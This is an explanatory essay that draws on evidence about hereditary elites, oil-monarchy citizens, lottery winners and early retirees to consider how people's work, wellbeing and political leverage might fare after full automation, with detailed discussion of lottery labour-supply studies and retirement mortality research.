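# What leisured classes, rentier states, lottery winners and early retirees show about life after automation

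## The question and the groups that can help answer it

What happens to people, and to their influence over government, when nobody needs their work? Most adults live by working for pay, and most governments rely heavily on taxing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could end both arrangements. Nobody has lived in an economy where machines do nearly all the paid work, so there is no direct evidence. But we have a good deal of evidence about people who live on money they don't have to work for: hereditary elites, citizens of oil monarchies, lottery winners and early retirees.

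The question is partly about wellbeing (how people without jobs fill their days, whether they stay healthy, what earns them respect) and partly about power (why a government would keep paying or listening to people it doesn't need). Research on wellbeing is plentiful. Iason Gabriel (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, surveyed it for the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses, and identified three things that matter: whether people chose to stop working, whether they found elsewhere what a job provides besides pay, and how the society around them regards and supports people who don't work. Research on power is patchier, and more of it is historical.

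### Keynes and the idle rich

The worry about wellbeing is at least a century old. The British economist John Maynard Keynes set it out in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which he first gave as a talk to small societies in 1928 and expanded into a lecture in June 1930, with the world economy in depression. He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and the struggle for subsistence would be more or less over. Along the way, people would find ways of saving labour faster than they found new uses for it, causing "technological unemployment". Keynes thought this unemployment would pass, but he dreaded the leisure that would follow.

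To guess how ordinary people would cope with it, he looked at people who already didn't need to work. He called the wealthy "our advance guard" and wrote that, judging by their behaviour, "the outlook is very depressing". He also pointed to the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but had found nothing they liked better. He wrote that nervous breakdowns were already common among them.

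Keynes's criticism of the rich was aimed at people with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties", so a landowner with an estate to run could have done well by his account. He was also more hopeful than his most quoted lines suggest. He felt sure that with practice people would use abundance better than the rich of 1930 did. In the meantime he wanted to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because he thought most people would need some work to be content.

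Keynes's account of the idle rich is weak evidence because it was his impression, and he gave no figures and named no cases. He also said almost nothing about power. He listed four things that would set the pace of progress: control of population, avoidance of war and civil strife, trust in science, and the rate of saving. He did not include who would own the machines or why a government would keep listening to people it no longer needed.

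Citizens now supply the state with tax revenue and with the people who staff its security forces and run its legal system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI systems supply all three instead, the state has less reason to invest in its citizens or give them a say. The paper's existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or a similar source and little from taxing its people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a similar argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who call it "the intelligence curse".

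### What the terms mean

Full automation means that machines can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, used a stricter definition, under which machines could be built to do the job in any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It excluded work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service. Both definitions concern what machines can do, whether or not they do the work yet. People might well keep working under full automation, out of habit or because they like it, but employers wouldn't need them.

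Economists disagree about what would happen to wages. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Total wages end up no lower than before, but the economy grows so much that labour's share shrinks towards zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds the reservation that people's capacity to check what machines produce would remain the bottleneck, which would keep some human work valuable. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse, perhaps below subsistence. Wages would be a minor part of total income whether Restrepo's model or *Life after work* is right about their level.

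Most people would then depend on unearned income, meaning income that does not come from their own work, such as dividends, rents, prizes, pensions and state transfers. "Unearned" is not meant as a criticism here, and a pension counts as unearned even if the pensioner paid contributions for forty years.

Economists use "rent" to mean the income from controlling something scarce, minus the cost of supplying it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, then $60 of the price is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the field.

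A leisured class is a group whose members live on other people's labour and aren't expected to work for pay. Such people weren't necessarily idle, and many governed, fought or managed land.

Political voice is the ability to influence rulers through votes, assemblies, organisations, protest or bargaining. It differs from leverage, which is what rulers would lose if a group withheld its taxes, labour, military service or consent. A group can have one without much of the other. A pensioner in a democracy, for example, has a vote but little to withhold. A dictator depends heavily on his soldiers' service, even though they have no vote. Much of the argument about power after automation is about whether people can keep their political voice after they lose leverage, and for how long.

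### The four groups

Hereditary elites offer the longest record. European aristocrats lived on income from land and court appointments, and Spartan citizens lived on farms that a subject population, the helots, worked for them. Some elites were stipendiary classes, hereditary groups to whom the state paid a regular income because of birth or past service. The best-known are the samurai of Japan and the bannermen of Qing China. Because these arrangements lasted for generations, they also show what can happen when the payer runs short of money or becomes less willing to pay.

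The citizens of the Gulf oil monarchies come closest to a whole nation living on rent. Their governments collect the oil money and pass part of it on to them, often through public jobs, while migrants do much of the other work. Writers on AI sometimes badly misdescribe these countries. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Any account of how rulers treat people they don't need has to explain why those two governments have spent so much on their citizens.

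Lottery winners are few, and they continue to live among people with jobs, but they are useful as evidence because they won by chance. Some prizes resemble a private basic income. The Swedish scratch card Triss, for example, has a prize that pays between 10,000 and 50,000 kronor a month (roughly $1,400 to $7,000) for ten to fifty years.

Early retirees are by far the largest group. They stop work with years of life ahead of them and live on pensions and savings. In pay-as-you-go pension systems such as Spain's, current workers' contributions fund current pensions, so other people's labour supports early retirees much as it supported aristocrats, though the retirees used to work and contribute too.

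None of the four is a close match for people after full automation, and they miss in different places.

| Group | Where the income comes from | Who does the work | Who is exempt | Arms, votes or property | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hereditary elites | Land, offices, state stipends | Peasants, servants, serfs or slaves | A small minority | Often arms, land and high office | No, they inherited it |
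| Citizens of oil monarchies | Oil and gas rents, by way of the state | Largely migrants | Citizens only; in some states a minority of residents | Some property, few votes that bind the ruler | No, they inherited it |
| Lottery winners | A prize | Everybody else, and often the winner too | A tiny minority | The same votes as their neighbours, plus the prize | They chose to play, and can keep their jobs |
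| Early retirees | Pensions and savings | Mostly younger people | A minority, mostly in late middle age | Votes, often a home and savings | Some did; illness or dismissal forced others |
| People after full automation | Dividends, and transfers out of machine-made income | Machines | Nearly everyone | Votes in democracies, property for some, few arms | Mostly not |

The biggest difference between these groups and a society without jobs is that each group stopped working, or never started, while other people carried on. A lottery winner who quits still has neighbours who leave for the office. None of the four groups can show whether not having a job would be easier or harder to bear if nobody had one. It might be easier because there would be nobody to feel inferior to, or harder because the routines and expectations that idle people take from a working society would also be gone.

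Choice is also a problem, given the weight Gabriel puts on it. A happy early retiree who spent ten years planning to retire is a poor guide to someone whose occupation disappeared. For politics, the most relevant column is the one on arms, votes and property. An armed nobility could deter a king from cutting it off. After full automation, ordinary citizens would start with votes and some property, but with much less that they could threaten to withhold.

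### Selection, and how to get round it

Even a group that looks like a good match may consist of unusual people. This problem is called selection, and it occurs when whatever put people in the group also made them different from everyone outside it.

Early retirement is the clearest case. Among former Shell Oil employees in the United States who lived to 65, those who had retired at 55 then died at a rate 37 percent higher than those who had retired at 65. *Mortality and life expectancy of professional fire fighters in Hamburg, Germany* cites that result alongside its own finding that firefighters who retired early had a death rate 35 percent above that of the general population. The paper concludes that retirement in itself seems to be a risk factor for early death.

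Poor health can cause both early retirement and early death. A firefighter with failing lungs, for example, is likely to retire early and die early, and the retirement may have nothing to do with the death. In the Employee Benefit Research Institute's *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey*, 46 percent of American retirees said they had stopped working sooner than planned, and 41 percent of those blamed a health problem or disability. Poor health can also show up long before retirement. *Midlife cardiovascular health factors as predictors of retirement age* followed Helsinki businessmen who had rated their own health in 1974, when they were mostly in their forties. Among those who went on to retire by 58, 3.7 percent had rated their health very good, compared with 8.7 percent of those who worked to 65 or later.

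Excluding people who retired because they were ill may not be enough to isolate the effect of retirement. The Hamburg paper cites a British study that excluded them, and men who had retired early for other reasons still died at nearly twice the rate of men in work. This could be because retirement harmed them, or because some were ill but gave another reason, or were worse off in ways nobody recorded.

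The bias does not always run in the same direction. Hasselhorn, Leinonen and colleagues (2022), in *The differentiated roles of health in the transition from work to retirement*, agree that poor health is a strong predictor of leaving early, but they also describe people who leave because they are well, can afford to and want to enjoy retirement while they are still healthy. When Finland lowered a retirement age, healthier workers were more likely to retire earlier because of the change. Selection makes retirement look deadly in one sample and could make it look good for health in another, so there is no standard correction to apply.

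Much of what we know about aristocrats' daily lives comes from memoirs, which Clara Collier draws on for court life in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*. But aristocrats who wrote memoirs were not typical of their class. Archives are much more likely to preserve the views of a nobleman with a grievance than those of a contented one who hunted, dined and never kept a diary.

Researchers can get around selection by looking for cases where something close to chance sorted people into groups. Economists call these cases natural experiments. They are real-life events, such as a lottery draw or a change in pension law, that resemble a randomised trial. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), written when three economists won the prize for this work, gives admission cut-offs and income thresholds as other examples.

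Lottery studies take people who each won a single prize in the same draw and compare those who won a lot with those who won a little. Luck alone decided who won more, so before the draw the two groups were alike on average in health, ambition and everything else. If they differ years later in how much they work or how well they are, the money caused the difference.

People who buy more lottery tickets win more, and heavy buyers may be unlike other people. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by sorting Swedish players into "cells" within which the size of the prize was random. One cell holds the 1,509 people who won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw of a savings account that paid prizes instead of interest. Fixed prizes ran from 1,000 to 2 million kronor, and their size did not depend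 on how much the winner had saved. The full sample covers about 200,000 people. Almost 1,500 of the prizes were worth at least a million kronor, and a million kronor was nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income in 2000. About half of all Swedes held one of these accounts in the late 1980s, so the common complaint that lottery studies cover unusual people has less force here.

Pension reforms allow a similar comparison for retirement. Spaniards who first paid into social security before 1 January 1967 could claim a pension voluntarily from the age of 60, while those who started later had to wait until 65. In *The Effect of Removing Early Retirement on Mortality*, Bellés-Obrero, Jiménez-Martín and Ye (2025) compared people who started in 1966 with people who started in 1967. The government published the detailed rules, including the cut-off, on 18 January 1967, so nobody could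 have taken a job early to qualify. The researchers also checked that the two groups had similar first occupations and working lives in their thirties, decades before the pension age could affect them.

A natural experiment measures the effect only on people whose behaviour it changed, according to the Nobel Prize account. In Spain only about 22 percent of those who started in 1966 claimed a regular pension at 60, so the reform provides evidence about people who would have used the right to leave early, but little about those who would have stayed on regardless.

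The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, introducing a study of American lottery winners, explains that researchers need changes in income that are specific to one person, with the rest of the economy held fixed. Lottery draws provide such changes, but this is also a deeper limit on what they can show about full automation, which would change everybody's income at once, along with prices, customs and the bargaining position of anyone who used to work.

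Lotteries pick winners at random, but no similar process created oil monarchies or hereditary elites such as the samurai. Historians and political scientists therefore have to compare whole societies that differ in many ways at once. As a result, the evidence is strongest on how a windfall affects one household and much weaker on how rulers treat people whose work they don't need.

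## What lottery winners and heirs do with money they did not earn

Most people who come into money by luck keep working, though somewhat less. Two large studies of lottery winners found this, and their estimates of the reduction differ mostly because they use different units. In Sweden, a household's earnings over the ten years after a win fall by about a tenth of the prize. In the United States, a household earns about 50 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income.

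### How much less winners work

Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish lottery players in groups where chance alone set the size of the prize. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered the winner's pre-tax earnings by roughly 80,000 kronor in total over ten years, or about half of an average year's income. Earnings dropped immediately and stayed lower, with the effect fading only slightly as winners reached retirement age. Most of the drop came from shorter hours. Winning a million kronor cut the working week by about 1.3 hours and lowered the chance of having a job by only two percentage points.

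Eighty thousand out of a million is 8 percent. Winners' husbands and wives also cut back, by a bit under half as much as the winners themselves, and counting them raises the response by 24 percent. That brings the household's total to about a tenth of the prize. (The estimate for spouses covers five years, so the tenth is approximate.)

Men and women responded similarly, as did people with and without degrees. High earners cut their earnings by about twice as much per krona won as everyone else, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Winners paid in monthly instalments cut back about as much as those who got a lump sum of the same value, which is relevant because a public dividend would presumably also come in instalments.

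*How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) uses US tax records to follow 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. The records don't show who else played in the same draw, so the study compares each year's winners with people who won later. Earnings in the two groups moved together until the first group won. Afterwards the winners earned about $3,800 a year less than they would have without the win, a fall of about 11 percent.

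Golosov and colleagues treated each after-tax prize as yearly income spread evenly over the rest of the winner's life. Each extra dollar of this yearly income lowered household earnings by 52 cents. The lower earnings reduced taxes by about 11 cents, so the household had about 58 cents more to spend.

The response rose with income, from 31 cents in the poorest quarter of households to 67 cents in the richest. But poorer winners were more likely to stop work altogether. For every $100,000 of winnings, a winner's chance of having a job fell by about five percentage points in the poorest quarter and about two in the richest. Richer winners mostly kept working and gave up part of a larger salary.

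### Putting the two figures on one scale

The Swedish figure of one tenth is ten years of lost earnings divided by the whole prize, while the American figure of 52 cents is one year of lost earnings divided by one year's share of the prize.

A prize of $100,000 after tax, won at 44, about the average age in the American sample, is worth about $4,100 a year if spread evenly up to the age of 80 at 2.5 percent interest. An American household that wins this prize earns about $2,300 a year less, or 56 cents for each dollar of that yearly amount, which is close to the study's average for winners of all ages. A Swedish household earns about $1,300 a year less, or 32 cents for each dollar. Over ten years, the Swedish household's lost earnings add up to roughly a tenth of the prize, allowing for some fading as people retire.

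The ten-year window also misses part of the drop in earnings. A 25-year-old winner has forty working years left, and in the Swedish team's model, winners under 45 lose most of those earnings after the tenth year. In the published version of the study, Cesarini and colleagues use the model to estimate that, over a lifetime, someone who wins at 20 gives up 17 cents of earnings per dollar won, while someone who wins at 60, with few working years left, gives up 4 cents.

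Taxes affect the measurement of both winnings and lost earnings. The US government taxes lottery winnings as ordinary income, so the American study uses winnings after tax. Using the pre-tax amount would make the response look little more than half as large, because winners would seem to have received more money than they did. The Swedish lifetime figures refer to take-home pay, which falls by much less than earnings do because a Swede who earns less also pays a good deal less tax.

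Golosov and colleagues went through these choices one at a time. For Sweden, they used the Swedish team's own model for a person who wins at 30.

| Loss per extra dollar of yearly unearned income | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings before tax, 2.5% interest | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's earnings before tax, 2.5% interest | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Winner's earnings before tax, 1.5% interest | 49 cents | 28 cents |
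| Winner's earnings after tax, 1.5% interest | 41 cents | 14 cents |

The top row is the one to use for households, and it shows a Swedish response a bit over a third smaller than the American one. Sweden's reputation for a tiny response comes from the measure in the bottom row. An older survey of Massachusetts winners had also found a tiny response in the United States, 11 cents, but it counted winnings before tax and only the winner's own earnings. It also assumed an interest rate of 10 percent, which makes a lump sum look like a much bigger yearly income than it is. On the same assumptions, the newer American data give 13 cents. Economists had cited the 11-cent and 14-cent figures as evidence that unearned income barely affects work, and some had built models of the whole economy on that assumption.

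Golosov and colleagues treat the remaining gap as a difference between countries, and they warn against applying one country's estimate to another. But differences in method could account for a good part of it. When Cesarini and colleagues ignored the draws and tracked individual winners over time, the drop in earnings was about 50 percent larger than in their main analysis. That would raise their estimate from 33 cents to about 50, almost exactly the American figure. This is only a suspicion, because the American study also uses later winners as a comparison group, so the two methods aren't identical. Still, I would not assume that Americans are more inclined than Swedes to cut back on work.

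### A household with an extra $20,000 a year

Suppose a couple earns $60,000 a year and starts receiving another $20,000 a year, after tax, for life. By the American estimate, they keep working but cut their earnings by about $10,000, to about $50,000. Their total income is then about $70,000, and they spend nearly $12,000 a year more than before. By the Swedish estimate, they cut their earnings by a little under $7,000.

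The example's payment of $10,000 a year to each adult is within the range the data cover. The average prize in the American study was worth about $8,000 a year per adult, and common proposals for a basic income in the United States run from $6,000 to $12,000. The $10,000 cut in earnings is an average. About 40 percent of the fall in household earnings came from people who stopped working, so somebody would quit in a few couples, while many others would change their hours only a little.

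All of this assumes that the couple's employers still want them. The lottery studies measure how much people choose to work when the same jobs are open to them at the same pay. If machines took both jobs, the couple would lose $60,000 in earnings whatever they preferred, and would have to live on $20,000. We could not work out that loss from the 52 cents. At most, the figure suggests that many people with a moderate unearned income would still want a job, and under full automation it would indicate how many people wanted one but couldn't get it.

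Nor does it help to extend the line to bigger payments. At 52 cents per dollar, the couple would stop earning altogether once their unearned income reached about $115,000 a year. But the response per dollar shrinks as prizes grow. American winners of less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, and winners of more than a million cut theirs by less than $1, partly because nobody can earn less than nothing. (For a payment that nearly everyone gets at once, Alaska's dividend is a closer test.)

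### Heirs

Lottery prizes are rare and unexpected, while inheritances amount to 10 to 15 percent of national income in rich countries, and heirs often expect them. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, thought a large inheritance led the heir to live "a less useful and less worthy life". In *Inheritance and Labor Supply*, Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues (2026) used tax records from the Swiss canton of Bern for 2002 to 2019 to test whether inheriting makes people work less.

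The study covers 135,150 heirs and 5,340 lottery winners, all of whom received more than 10,000 francs. Heirs differ from people who inherit nothing, so the study compares heirs of the same age who inherited different amounts in the same year. Unlike lottery prizes, the amounts inherited weren't random. However, people about to inherit a lot had the same earnings trend over the previous three years as those about to inherit a little, which makes it more believable that the money caused what followed.

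Heirs who received more went on to earn less, and their earnings stayed lower. Doubling the size of an inheritance reduced later earnings by about 3 percent, and doubling a lottery win reduced them by about 5.5 percent. With all ages pooled, this difference could easily be chance because there were so few lottery winners, but it was statistically significant among people aged 55 to 64, who also reduced their earnings most. Among heirs aged 60 to 64, early retirement accounted for nearly all of the drop in earnings. Windfalls did not clearly raise earnings in any age group.

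Brülhart and colleagues favor the explanation that heirs' earnings fall less than lottery winners' after the money arrives because heirs adjust beforehand. Someone who expects to inherit a house and a portfolio at 58 can choose an easier career at 30, and the study would then miss that part of the response. The researchers also checked whether the gap arises because people who play lotteries are unusually eager to stop working, but found that heirs who played the lottery responded much like other heirs. In their model of a whole working life, each inherited franc reduces earnings by up to 31 centimes, compared with 15 for each franc won in a lottery. The 31-centime estimate depends on an assumption about how much of an inheritance heirs foresee, so it is much less certain than the measured drop after receipt.

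Anticipation matters for automation because people would know a guaranteed public income was coming. Those who grew up expecting one could plan their schooling and careers around it, as heirs can. Lottery studies would not capture that effect, and the Swiss data miss some of it because they start at age 30. Still, the model estimates that inheritance reduces total work in the economy by only 0.5 to 1.9 percent, with a central estimate of 0.8 percent. Carnegie, however, was worried about very large fortunes. The average inheritance in Bern was about three years' earnings, which is enough to retire a little early but far too little to live on from age 30.

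### Whether winners go back to their old level

Many people believe that winning the lottery doesn't make you happy. The usual source is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners from their areas and took less pleasure in everyday events.

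Brickman and his co-authors had expected this on theoretical grounds. Ordinary pleasures would seem dull beside the thrill of winning, and winners would get used to the new pleasures that money bought, a process psychologists call adaptation. In its strong form, the theory holds that people return to their old level of happiness whatever happens to them, as if on a treadmill. The press treated the study as proof. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, for example, cites it as a classic study showing that a lottery cannot buy happiness.

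Twenty-two lottery winners are too few to show that winning doesn't make people happier. According to *Study Brickman et al. (1978)* in the World Database of Happiness, 48 percent of the winners approached did not take part, and those who did may have been unusual. The bigger problem is that the estimate is imprecise. Based on figures that later researchers calculated for the study, the winners were about 0.17 standard deviations happier than the comparison group, with a margin of error from 0.4 below that group to 0.7 above it. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) A gain of 0.7 would be very large, so although the study found no effect, it could not rule out a big one.

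Forty years later, *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018) provided a much better test. In 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws, Sweden's statistics agency sent a questionnaire to players from the same lotteries as the Swedish work study, except the savings accounts. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that people wouldn't answer as winners. Of 4,840 cases, 69 percent responded, and prize size did not affect whether people responded. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers, which stopped them from searching for a result they liked.

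The survey measured several things that people often call happiness. Respondents rated their life satisfaction, meaning their judgement of their life as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10. They reported separately how happy they were, and answered twelve mental health questions about how often they had had various good and bad feelings in the past two weeks. They also rated their satisfaction with their finances.

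| Effect of each $100,000 won, 5 to 22 years later | Standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | +0.067 | Yes |
| Life satisfaction | +0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | +0.016 | No |
| Mental health | +0.013 | No |

These effects are small. For life satisfaction, 0.037 standard deviations is about 0.07 of a point on the ten-point scale. A prize of roughly $330,000, enough to provide $20,000 a year for twenty years, would raise it by about a quarter of a point. That is about as much as one would predict from comparing richer and poorer Swedes, so the money itself seems to account for the whole link between income and life satisfaction. For happiness and mental health, the effect of winning was only about a third of what the same comparison predicts, so richer people seem to feel better from day to day largely for reasons other than their money.

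The gain in life satisfaction lasted. People who had won at least eleven years before the survey showed an effect at least as large as more recent winners did. Early and late winners may differ in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always return to their old level of satisfaction. The case against adaptation is weaker for happiness. Lindqvist and colleagues surveyed nobody within five years of a win, so they can't tell whether winners felt much happier at first and then got used to it, or never felt much happier at all. Their estimate for happiness is almost the same as the one from Brickman and his co-authors' 1978 study once both are on the same scale. Brickman and his co-authors may have been roughly right about feelings, but the popular conclusion that the money made no lasting difference to people's lives went too far.

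Winners' gain in life satisfaction seems to come mostly from being more satisfied with their finances. They were no more satisfied than others with their health, friends, relatives, homes or neighbourhoods, and only slightly more satisfied, if at all, with their spare time. When the researchers took satisfaction with finances into account, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73 percent. This kind of calculation can't prove causation, but it fits the way winners behave. They usually spend the money slowly, put a good share into safe investments and go on working, so the main benefit appears to be fewer money worries.

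The survey offers little direct support for the claim that a steady monthly payment makes people more satisfied. The clear gains were among people who had won lump sums. Winners of monthly payments, the prize most like a basic income, showed no clear gain in life satisfaction. This contrast may mean nothing, because only 378 monthly winners responded and the researchers ran twenty such comparisons, one of which would be expected to show a difference by chance.

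### What winners keep

The survey also provides very little evidence about life without a job, because winning a million kronor led only about two in a hundred people to stop working. By 2016 the average player in the survey was about 60, and roughly half left the question about satisfaction with work blank, probably because they had retired. The researchers dropped that question. The results therefore describe people who had some extra money on top of a job or a pension after a normal career.

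Even winners who cut back on work still had the option of a job, and they used it. In the American data, an extra $10,000 a year made workers about two percentage points more likely to have moved to an employer that paid less on average, and about two points less likely to have moved to one that paid more. Golosov and colleagues think these workers were accepting lower pay in return for better conditions. Some winners started small businesses that earned $15,000 a year or less, though winning did not increase the number of more profitable ones. People with some money can turn down a bad job or try a risky one. Under full automation, most of those choices would disappear, and someone who disliked having nothing to do could not easily go back to work.

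Winners also still live among people with jobs. This plausibly helps them, but it is true of every winner in every sample, so lottery studies can't show how much.

A prize makes people richer than their neighbours as well as richer than they were, and Lindqvist and colleagues note that their data can't separate the two effects. If part of the gain in life satisfaction comes from getting ahead of other people, a payment to everyone would not reproduce it. Winners also received the money on top of what they already had, and they kept their votes and, if they wanted them, their wages. After automation, unearned income would have to replace wages, and many people would have less than before. Lindqvist and colleagues note that losing money may hurt more than gaining it helps. Lottery studies can't test this, because nobody in them lost more than the price of a ticket.

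## What leaving work early does to health and the mind

Most lottery winners keep their jobs, so we have to look at retirees to learn what happens to people who stop working. The evidence is mixed. Spaniards who lost the right to retire early died sooner, but Austrian men who retired early also died sooner. On most other measures of health, retirement seems to help a little or make no difference. It may harm memory, although the more careful studies are less likely to find this. The effect probably depends on what job people leave, whether they wanted to leave it and what they do afterwards.

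### How a pension rule becomes an experiment

Pension rules help separate the effects of retirement from those of the poor health that often causes it, because they treat nearly identical people differently. Under a Danish reform of 2011, someone born on 30 June 1954 could draw early retirement benefits at 60 and a half, while someone born a day later had to wait until 61. RFBerlin's *Working Longer and Staying Healthy?* compares people born in the weeks before and after that cut-off. The two groups should be equally healthy at the start, so any later difference is probably due to the rule.

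Another version uses the eligibility age itself. Everybody reaches it eventually, so there is no unaffected group of the same age to compare with. But health worsens gradually with age, whereas the number of people retiring jumps in the month when pensions become available. If deaths also jump in that month, retirement is the most likely cause.

A rule changes the plans of only some people, so researchers usually scale up its average effect. Economists call a rule used this way an instrument. Suppose a reform makes people retire six months later on average and raises their chance of dying within ten years by one percentage point. If the reform harmed them only by keeping them at work, a full year of extra work would raise the chance by two points. But a reform that also cuts pensions could harm people without changing when they retire, and researchers would wrongly attribute that harm to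 the extra work.

### Deaths in Spain, the United States and Austria

Bellés-Obrero and colleagues followed 40,737 people who had started paying into social security within a year of the cut-off date in Spain's 1967 reform. Those who had started too late to retire at 60 left their last job about four months later on average, and 11 percent more of them died between 60 and 69, or about nine extra deaths per thousand people on top of the usual eighty. In an ordinary comparison of the same people, by contrast, those who worked longer tended to live longer, because healthy people tend to work longer.

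The increase in deaths is 32 percent when scaled up to a full year of extra work. This figure is less certain than the 11 percent because it assumes that the reform raised deaths only by delaying retirement. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues tested whether the reform also harmed people by changing their pensions, and found that allowing for pension income made little difference. The 11 percent may be too low. Some people recorded as starting after the cut-off retired at 60, which was illegal, so the records must contain mistakes. When the researchers removed people whose start dates were clearly wrong, the number of extra deaths doubled.

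Working longer mostly harmed people in hard jobs. In industries with many workplace accidents, an extra year of work raised the chance of dying in one's sixties by 4.3 percentage points. People in safer industries delayed retirement by nearly twice as long, and their death rate didn't change. Low-skilled workers also fared much worse than others, but that comparison is less reliable because the reform had pushed a few people into low-skilled jobs. Working longer also looked more dangerous in stressful jobs than in calm ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

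In the United States, men start dying slightly more often as soon as they can claim Social Security, the public pension, at 62. About a third of Americans claim it immediately. Fitzpatrick and Moore, in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, used exact dates of birth and death and found that male deaths jump by 2 percent just after the 62nd birthday. The increase for women was smaller and less certain. NBER's summary of the study, also titled *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), reports that the jump amounts to 11,000 additional deaths between 1979 and 2012. It was larger among unmarried men and men who hadn't finished high school, who were also more likely to leave work at 62. Deaths did not jump at 62 in the years when the pension started at 65, nor do they jump at other ages.

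Traffic accidents, chronic lung disease and lung cancer account for nearly half of the extra male deaths. Men with more free time might drive or smoke more, but a few months of retirement can't cause lung cancer, so some of these men were probably already ill and died a little sooner than they otherwise would have. The study can't show whether the higher death rate lasts.

In the late 1980s, as Austria's steel industry was shedding tens of thousands of workers, the government extended unemployment benefits for older people in some regions, which let them leave work about three years early. *Fatal Attraction?* (Kuhn, Staubli and colleagues, 2020) compared eligible workers with similar workers who weren't. For men, each year of earlier retirement raised the risk of premature death by 5.5 percent and shortened life by 2.2 months. Women brought their retirement forward by more than men did, but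 the study found no significant effect on their death rate.

A 2018 draft, summarised in NBER's *Early Retirement and Mortality Rates of Blue-Collar Men* (2018), gave a somewhat higher estimate for men overall and found that the effect was nearly twice as large for those who had spent time on sick leave. The draft left out steelworkers, so the result doesn't simply reflect what happened to men whose plants had closed. Lost income doesn't explain it either, because Austrian benefits and pensions were generous. An early version of the research, by Kuhn, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2010), found more deaths from heart disease among men who could leave early, and suggested that they had started to smoke, drink or sit around more.

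### Why the death rates disagree

The type of job alone can't explain why these results differ, because having to stay at work harmed manual workers in Spain, while leaving work harmed blue-collar men in Austria. To help show what else might matter, the table adds several studies that Bellés-Obrero and colleagues describe to the three above. The percentages cover different ages and periods, so only their direction is comparable.

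| Group | What changed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, general workforce | Lost the right to a pension at 60 | Up 11% at ages 60 to 69 |
| Sweden, male army officers | Could retire at 60 instead of 65 | Down 26% by age 70 |
| Netherlands, male civil servants | Could retire several years early for a limited time | Down 47% within five years |
| Netherlands, men aged 62 to 65 | Paid less tax if they kept working | Down 32% within five years among those who retired later |
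| Norway, whole population | Could claim a pension two to five years earlier | No effect |
| France, private-sector workers | Had financial reasons to retire later | No effect at ages 61 to 79 |
| Israel, married men | Paid less tax on continued work | No effect at 65 to 74, more deaths at 75 to 85 |
| Austria, older men | Could leave about three years early on unemployment benefits | Up 5.5% for each year of earlier exit |
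| United States, men | Reached the age when public pensions start | Up 2% at once |

In the two Dutch studies, death rates fell both among civil servants who could leave early and among men who stayed on because of a tax break. These results seem contradictory as evidence on whether retirement is healthy, but both groups had gained an option they were free to refuse, as had the Swedish officers. The Spaniards had lost an option, and their death rate rose. Bellés-Obrero and colleagues similarly suggest that working longer does more harm when the government abolishes early retirement than when it merely makes it less attractive.

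Whether people chose to stop working makes sense of most of the results in the table, but the American men are an exception. Nobody forced them to claim a pension at 62. Some had probably lost their jobs or become too ill to work and were waiting for the pension to start, but the study doesn't show how many. The Austrians had also formally gained an option, but in a region where employers were in trouble, many older workers may have felt that they had little choice. The 2010 version of the Austrian study reports some evidence that it mattered whether men had left voluntarily.

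### Health short of death

Most studies of retirement look at illness, mood or how healthy people say they are, and their results are more favourable. *The causal effect of retirement on health* (2022) collected 576 results from 61 studies that tried to isolate retirement's effect. Retirement improved health in 36 percent of the results and worsened it in 15 percent. The rest showed no clear effect. Results differed mainly because studies measured different outcomes, and especially because only some measured deaths.

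In *Retirement and Health Outcomes in a Meta-Analytical Framework*, Filomena and Picchio (2021) criticized an earlier version of the 576-result study for counting results in this way, which ignores how large the effects are. They used only peer-reviewed journal articles and accounted for each estimate's precision. Of 275 estimates from 85 articles, 28 percent showed better health, 13 percent worse health and nearly 60 percent no clear effect. After they corrected for journals' possible preference for striking results, the average effect was small and barely distinguishable from zero.

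Retirement may have a bad reputation partly because studies that find it harms health get more attention. Estimates of harm came from articles with about 20 citations a year, compared with 12 for estimates of benefit and 10 for those that showed no clear effect. Estimates of harm have also become rarer, falling from 27 percent of all estimates published before 2010 to 9 percent of those published from 2015 onwards.

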